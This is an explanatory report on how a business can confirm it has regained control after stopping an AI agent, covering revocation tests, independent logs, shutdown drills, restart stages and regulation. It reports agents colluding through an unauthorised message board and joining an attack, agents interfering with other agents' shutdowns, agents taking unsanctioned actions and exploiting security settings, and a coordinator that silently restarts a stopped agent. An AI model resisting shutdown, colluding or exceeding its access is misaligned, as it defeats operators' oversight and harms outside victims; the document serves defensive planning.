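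One way is to send fewer cases to people. The shop could postpone forty cases an hour that nobody is waiting for, such as automatic credits for price changes. It could also let a simple program without a language model pay another fifty small refunds an hour where the warehouse has confirmed the return. That leaves thirty an hour, which three people can handle. The program will pay some refunds that a person would have refused, so it needs a daily limit. Closing the refund form on the website would reduce the number of cases faster, but many customers would telephone instead and take up the same people's time.

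If intake stays too high, someone has to rank the cases. Urgent repairs, such as recalling a payment sent to the wrong account before the bank processes it at 17:00, still come first. Customers who urgently need their money could come next. But with ninety cases an hour left over, no one would ever reach the lowest-ranked ones, so one of the three people could work only on the oldest cases.

Another model may also be able to take over. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio advises businesses to seek alternative models and avoid depending on a single provider. This helps if a provider has switched its model off, but not if the agent was paused because of a wrong order record or a leaked payment key, since the replacement would use the same record or key. ITPro also cites a survey by the software company Kiteworks in which 79% of 459 security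 and compliance professionals had no tested way to shut down a running agent. A vendor's survey may not be representative, but companies that have never tested a shutdown are unlikely to know how many cases their staff could handle after one.

Staff can handle those cases only if they still know how. Bainbridge suggests letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or training them on a simulator if that isn't practical. At the shop, each of the three people could process five refunds by hand per shift, which would take each person half an hour. Some should be difficult, such as refunds to closed cards or for partial returns. A simulator can add faults that rarely occur in real work. It can't prepare people for specific faults nobody has foreseen, so Bainbridge recommends teaching general strategies for those.

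The company can also measure how much practice people get. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) defines intervention intensity as the number of steps people take divided by the number the agent takes. If the ratio in the shop's logs stays close to zero for months, its staff have probably had little practice. Regular manual work would also let the company measure the rate it now assumes to be ten cases an hour. If the actual rate were six, the backlog would grow by 102 cases an hour instead of 90.

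## Checking that control has returned

Tom Birch took charge of the case when he accepted the refund at 14:44, but control had not yet returned. Helen Marsh had noted that the old payment key still worked, so the agent's software, or anyone who had copied the key, could still pay customers. She also wrote that she had stopped the run and its sub-agent, but not how she knew they had stopped. Somebody should test a statement like that in a way that could prove it wrong before Birch relies on it.

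### Five tests

| Condition | Evidence | Who supplies it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The run is quiescent | After a long enough wait, the receiving systems show nothing pending and no new effects | The payment provider, the mail server and every other system the agent used | A new effect, or a request still in somebody's queue |
| The agent cannot act | The service refuses a harmless request with the old credential, and no timer, job or new login is left over from the run | The services that check credentials, and the administrator of the scheduler | One accepted request, or a login that nobody can explain |
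| The state of the work is known | Each entry in the effect record matches one in a receiving system, and the reverse. Unknown outcomes are marked as unknown | A colleague who compares the two lists | A payment on only one of the lists |
| The hold reasons are known | A colleague can explain from the hold list why each hold exists and who may release it. In a test copy, releasing one of two holds doesn't restart the run | The colleague, and the log of the gate | A hold without a reason, or a run that continues under an open hold |
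| A named operator has accepted charge and can act | Her acceptance in her own words, and a small harmless change that she makes in each system with her own login | The operator, and the logs of those systems | Two names or none, a failed login, or a manager who says that she may not decide |

Marsh shouldn't do the comparisons herself, because she may fill gaps in her own note from memory. A failed test means the condition is still open, and the note should list it as open, as Marsh did with the payment key. Nobody has to stop working on the case because of a failed test.

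### Logs that the agent did not write

The table omits the agent's own report. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion article from the autumn of 2026, advises companies to treat an agent's account of itself as a claim and the receiving system's log as evidence. The payment provider writes its own log, even if the agent's software crashes a moment later. The harness's log is better evidence than the model's summary, but it mostly shows what the harness sent, not what arrived.

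Receiving logs have weaknesses too. If the agent and the shop's website use the same payment key, the provider's log can't show which of them made a payment. Entries may appear late, and two companies' clocks may differ by a few seconds. The largest gap is a system whose log nobody thought to request. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), guidance from the US government agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, recommends routing an agent's network traffic through a monitored gateway. Marsh can then use the gateway's log to see every outside address the agent contacted and work out which companies' logs she needs.

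The operator can use these logs to count the effects that occurred after the pause. Suppose she pressed pause at 14:00:01 and the mail server's log shows one later effect, an e-mail that the sub-agent sent at 14:00:03. If the sub-agent had already handed the message to the server when she pressed the button, the pause merely came too late. If it handed the message over afterwards, the pause never reached the sub-agent, and an engineer needs to repair the fault. The time the server received the request usually shows which happened.

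A count of zero is informative only if the log would have recorded any effect that occurred. A clerk can check this by sending an e-mail to the shop's own address through the same server and timing how long the log entry takes to appear.

Products that stop AI agents differ in how much evidence they provide. Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents* reports that CrowdStrike's product terminates an agent, blocks it from restarting and cuts its network access. Help Net Security's *JetStream Security enables on-demand shutdown of compromised AI agents* (2026) says that JetStream's product revokes a single agent's access and keeps a timestamped record of every action. Such a record can show who stopped the agent and when, but a buyer should ask whether it includes confirmations from the payment provider and the mail server or only the product's own commands.

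### A request that has to fail

An engineer tests revocation by sending a request with the old credential. The request should be harmless if it succeeds, such as asking the payment provider for the shop's current balance. A person or a separate test program should send it, never the agent.

The refusal should give "invalid key" as the reason. A timeout could mean that the provider is down, and "not permitted" could mean that this key was never allowed to read balances but can still pay refunds. The engineer should send the same request with a valid key straight afterwards. If that request fails too, the first result doesn't prove that the old key was revoked. Sending the request from a machine outside the agent's network also helps, since a blocked connection looks like a revoked key until somebody restores the connection. If the service uses refresh tokens, the engineer has to try those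 as well.

A correct refusal shows only that one credential no longer works. Eurasia Review's *The Global Cloud Has A Revocation Problem* describes a 2026 attack on customers of ConnectWise, whose cloud backup service had permanent access to their Microsoft 365 accounts. The attackers compromised the service's identities and tried to sign in to more than 2,250 customers' environments. Microsoft found that credentials had been added and permissions changed in some of these environments. ConnectWise could switch off its own connections, but it couldn't tell what the attackers had left behind in each customer's environment, so customers had to check for themselves.

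The attackers were people using an automated tool, but an agent with permission to create logins could leave the same traces. The engineer should therefore compare the current list of logins, keys and connected applications with the list from before the run, and remove any new entry that can't be explained.

### How long to wait

Marsh can't declare the run quiescent the moment the provider refuses the old key. She has to wait at least as long as the slowest action takes and the longest-lived permission lasts. It is safer to add the two, because an agent can start its slowest action just before its last permission runs out. The log's own delay comes on top:

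waiting time = longest remaining permission + slowest action + log delay

In the earlier example of the mail token and the three-hour refund, the first two delays add up to 230 minutes. If the logs are up to two minutes behind, Marsh has to wait 232 minutes after a revocation at 14:00, so she can make her final check at 17:52. If she knows which delays belong to the same tool, the total falls to 183 minutes, and she can check at 17:03. For model access alone, the wait is at least 35 seconds in a system like OpenAI's Control Room.

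Waiting works only for actions and credentials that have a time limit. A four-hour test won't detect a job scheduled for the first of next month, and some refresh tokens never expire. Someone has to find and remove these jobs and tokens. If a service's slowest action has no known maximum delay, the accurate entry is "no new effects by 17:52", with a date for checking again.

Urgent work can go ahead during the wait. Birch can write to the customer at once, but he shouldn't tell his manager that the agent has stopped until the wait is over.

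### The stand-down drill

Tests that control has returned should be tried out before an emergency. In November 2026, Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposed a stand-down drill, in which an organisation tells an agent to stop and then checks that the agent has stopped all activity and can no longer reach any system. The article recommends that agents pass this drill before they get any access to real systems, especially in national security and critical infrastructure.

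It also requires organisations to test agents in teams, because of OpenAI's security test of July 2026. In that test, about 1,200 agents that were meant to work separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Testing one agent at a time could not have revealed this. OpenAI ran the agents with reduced safeguards, so the numbers don't predict how agents would behave in an office, but the argument for testing in groups doesn't depend on them.

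A laboratory study by Knecht, Schaller, Summerfield and Hagendorff, summarised in Financial Express' *AI 'kill switch' explained*, provides some further support. They tested 17 models to see whether one agent would interfere with another's shutdown. This happened in 38.3% of runs with several agents and in 8.4% of control runs. The tests took place in controlled environments, so they don't show that agents in use would resist a shutdown.

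Agents can also undo each other's shutdowns without resisting them. Suppose the shop has a coordinating agent that assigns refunds to other agents. When an operator stops one of them, the coordinator gets no reply, treats this as a crash and starts a replacement. The stopped agent passes its drill, but the replacement still issues the refund.

Before an agent has been given access, nobody can test whether that access can be withdrawn. In *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, Tsipursky proposes that network operators use a simulation instead. An employee asks a test agent to make several simulated changes, including a pending supplier notice and a queued account update, then withdraws permission halfway through. Someone then independently checks whether the queued actions stopped, the credentials are invalid, the delegated tasks have ended and the logs recorded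 it all.

At the shop, such a drill could run like this:

1. An engineer sets up a copy of the refund workflow with a simulated payment provider, mail server and ledger, each with its own log.
2. Several agents start on twenty invented refunds. At least one uses a sub-agent, and one sets a timer for the next morning.
3. A program picks the moment of the stop at random, because the result may depend on whether a payment has just left.
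4. The operator on duty stops the agents and revokes their access with the same tools she would use in an emergency.
5. After the waiting time, a colleague who didn't set up the drill goes through the five tests.
6. A second operator takes over the unfinished refunds from the note alone.

In some drills, the engineer should secretly leave one credential active. If the colleague still reports that everything has stopped, the checking is at fault, and earlier clean results may be worthless.

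Simulated services can't show how long the real payment provider takes to act on a revocation, so the engineer has to measure that separately. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* proposes a harder test for defence programmes, which should show under stress that they can revoke authority across all delegated processes and that their operators can continue essential work without the AI. For a shop, stress might mean a drill on the busiest afternoon of its quietest month, while its most experienced operator is on holiday.

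### What twenty clean drills prove

Suppose the shop runs twenty drills and control returns every time. It would be easy to conclude that stops practically always work, but the result is compatible with a fairly high failure rate. If each drill fails with probability *p*, the chance that *n* drills all succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which this chance has fallen to 5%:

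(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Drills without a failure | Failure rate that remains possible, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 59 | 5.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A system that fails one stop in seven would still pass twenty drills in a row about 5% of the time. Eurasia Review describes an evaluation by Britain's AI Security Institute in which agents took unsanctioned actions on the internet in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%, which is a more realistic rate. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access, and those actions weren't failed stops. But if the shop's stops failed that often, it would still see twenty clean drills in a row about 18% of the time.

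One failure in twenty drills raises the upper limit on the failure rate to about 22%. If an engineer then repairs the fault, the count restarts from zero, because the earlier drills tested a different system. The count also restarts after a change to the harness or the credentials, and probably after a new model version.

The calculation assumes that the drills are independent. Three hundred runs of the same script in one night aren't, because a single wrong setting would affect them all. In Khan's framework tests, an action beside an approval leaked every time and an action in a later step never did, so repeating either test three hundred times would have added almost nothing to the first result. Drills that vary the workflow, the stopping moment and the day provide much more information.

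It also assumes that real stops happen under conditions similar to the drills, which is harder to defend. People stop an agent because something unusual is happening, such as the payment provider being overloaded or the agent finding a login nobody knew about. Drills contain few such situations unless somebody adds them. Even a past incident can be hard to recreate. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, on a workshop held in May 2026, notes that AI systems may produce different outputs under similar conditions.

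Drills are therefore much better at finding faults than at showing that there are none. The shop can automate the technical part and run it every night with varied cases, which gives it 300 results in ten months. These results don't measure whether Birch can take over a case, and no company will interrupt its staff 300 times to test that. A few drills a year, with an honest review of what went wrong, are probably the best available test.

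### The practices of October 2026

On 16 October 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the National Security Agency (NSA) and NIST published the first joint government guidance on incidents in which agents themselves exceed their limits. The guidance uses the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" because a recent executive order directs agencies to do so, as ExecutiveGov explains.

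The document is about control incidents, in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise the limits its operator has set. For example, an agent could cause one by making an unauthorised payment on its own initiative. The agencies also define near-misses, which are events that presented a foreseeable risk of an incident. The ten practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting.

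NIST, NSA and CISA recommend that organisations prepare by setting up mechanisms to "rapidly block, contain, or terminate agent activity", writing a policy for responding to defined scenarios, and using software to enforce that policy automatically. Organisations should run drills for detection, response, recovery and reporting. They should also limit communication between agents to intended channels, and expect agents to frequently find and exploit mistakes in their security settings.

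The practices for response and recovery come closest to the tests above:

- **Shutdown policies.** Organisations should have them for unintended activity, failed controls, and monitors that break down or that somebody has tampered with, as The Vanguard USA reports. Software should stop the affected runs automatically and pause similar agents.
- **Preserved evidence.** This includes model weights, checkpoints, environments and tamper-resistant logs, to the extent that investigators need them. The National Law Review adds that it covers rejected actions too. People should verify the key facts, and a model from a different family should cross-check them.
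- **Revoked credentials.** Organisations should revoke the credentials the agent accessed, rebuild compromised environments and close any hidden routes back in.
- **Confirmed containment before restart.** Monitors, logging, network limits, shutdown mechanisms and permission limits all have to work first. Organisations should also check that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for instance by replaying it.

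Replaying the incident is a demanding and useful test. In OpenAI's September run, the monitor raised its alert but the automatic stop failed. A replay would have exposed this fault only if it continued past the alert to check that the run stopped.

Few companies plan for a broken monitor. If the program that watches the refund agent crashes, it sends no alerts, so nothing looks wrong. The shop could have the agent's access expire automatically unless the monitor confirms every minute that it is still running.

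The practices are voluntary. The agencies wrote the document primarily for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, but it says the practices "may also apply to deployers". None of its ten headings concerns finishing interrupted work. A laboratory can usually discard a failed evaluation, but a shop still has to give someone an answer about the 180 dollars. The National Law Review's summary nevertheless predicts that the practices will become a benchmark for reasonable care, which could matter to an ordinary company after an accident.

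### Identity systems and outside victims

TechRadar's article criticises the document for looking at incidents from the laboratory's side. The article counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised agent actions that four AI companies disclosed between July and October 2026. About half reached an outside organisation, and none of those organisations was training or evaluating an agent at the time.

He points out that the practices list four layers to monitor (the model, the harness, the host computer and the network) but leave out the identity layer, meaning the accounts, tokens and permissions an agent uses to act in other people's systems. He also notes that, under the practices, a laboratory should revoke credentials "under the organization's control", so a company whose systems the agent entered has to revoke its own.

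The author is co-founder and chief operating officer of Mitiga, which Cybernews describes as a cybersecurity company. His firm stands to gain if businesses monitor and investigate agents themselves, and his higher estimate of more than 80 cases is a personal tally. But his quotations from the document can be checked, and the ConnectWise case shows the same division of labour, because the supplier could cut its connections but could not inspect its customers' accounts.

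The agencies address these matters in part. Their document cites a NIST and CISA report on protecting identity tokens, as ExecutiveGov notes. The agencies also ask laboratories to set up channels for affected outsiders to report incidents, and to notify those whose systems an agent has compromised. The objection is therefore weaker on outside victims than on identity, because citing another report does not replace a monitoring practice.

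The article's most useful point for an operator may be how late companies disclose breaches. It reports that OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach, and that Google took about four months to confirm one that affected three companies. Many companies delete logs after 90 days. If a supplier's agent had changed orders in the shop's system, the shop could learn of it after its own logs were gone. Keeping payment and permission logs for a year would avoid that at modest cost.

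### Restarting in stages

An agent that passes all the tests may still need to return to full work gradually. OpenAI brought its research back workload by workload in August 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face. For two weeks, it had paused the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepares its latest models for release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to its own account in *Path to Astra* (2026).

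The order makes sense because smaller workloads can reveal a faulty control before it is needed for the most capable model. But the staged restart didn't prevent the September run, which came 23 days after the last step. Either the checks missed the fault in the automatic stop, or the fault arose later. Either possibility is a reason to repeat the tests after a restart as well as before it.

When ConnectWise began restoring its backup service on 28 October, each customer had to authorise the connection again before access returned.

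The shop could let the agent return in this order:

1. It looks up orders and drafts refunds, but people make the payments.
2. It pays refunds of up to 20 dollars, with a daily limit, and a person checks each one against the warehouse's records.
3. It pays refunds of up to 100 dollars, and a person checks a sample.
4. It returns to its old limits.

Each stage should end after a set number of correct cases, not a set number of days. After 300 refunds without a mistake, the error rate could still be 1%, by the same arithmetic as in the drills. At 120 cases an hour, that would mean more than one wrong refund every hour. Three people who each check ten refunds an hour need ten hours to check 300, so the second stage will take more than a working day. The agent goes back a stage after any failed test, and whoever approves each step should record which risk she has accepted. The October practices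 include keeping the same record when a laboratory restarts.

### What the law requires

Laws and bills about stopping AI mostly require a means of stopping it. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, mentioned earlier, requires that people be able to bring a high-risk system to a safe halt. High-risk uses include screening job applicants and assessing creditworthiness, so a refund agent would probably not count. In its announcement on 27 July 2026, JetStream claimed that the Act "now requires" such a halt, but an amendment that took effect the same day postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

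The Act also requires companies that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, which resembles the fifth condition. Article 14 requires that people be able to stop the system, but it doesn't require evidence after a stop that nothing is still running.

In the United States, Congress is considering several bills:

| Measure | Status | What it would require |
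|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Introduced in July 2026. A news report of 20 September described it as stalled | A means of stopping, plus power for the Department of Homeland Security to use it |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Introduced on 15 September | Standards and guidelines from NIST for controlling agents |
| AI Emergency Button Act | House bill introduced on 24 September. The Senate blocked a fast track for a separate bill of that name on 16 September | A means of stopping |
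| California's executive order | Signed on 18 September, with four expert advisers named on 23 September | Recommendations on a means of stopping and on continuing independent checks that it works |

The dates come from ITPro and Financial Express, and The Indian Express (2026) describes the Kill Switch Act as stalled. According to ITPro, it could be months before any federal bill becomes law. Another Senate bill would require large AI suppliers to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours, according to The Vanguard USA, but such a report wouldn't show that anyone had regained control.

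California's order comes closest to requiring proof that control has returned, because it calls for outsiders to verify regularly that the shutdown mechanism works. But a mechanism that passes inspection could still leave a payment in a bank's queue when it is later used, so these checks don't prove that control has returned after a particular shutdown. The Stop Rogue AI Act could go further if NIST included tests for the return of control in its standards, though nothing requires NIST to do so.

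Better technology alone wouldn't fill the gap. In the study discussed earlier, Perez examined 1,213 AI incidents and found no usable stop in roughly 80% of them. In four out of five of those cases, Financial Express reports, the missing element was legal rather than technical. For example, engineers may be able to shut a system down, but nobody has clear authority to order it.

A company can settle some of this by contract without waiting for legislators. Participants in NIST's workshop saw a need for stronger contract terms on incident notices and vendors' responsibilities. The shop could require its agent vendor to join two shutdown drills a year, state each service's maximum delay, hand over the receiving systems' logs within a day of any stop, and pay for an outside tester if the two sides disagree about whether the agent stopped.
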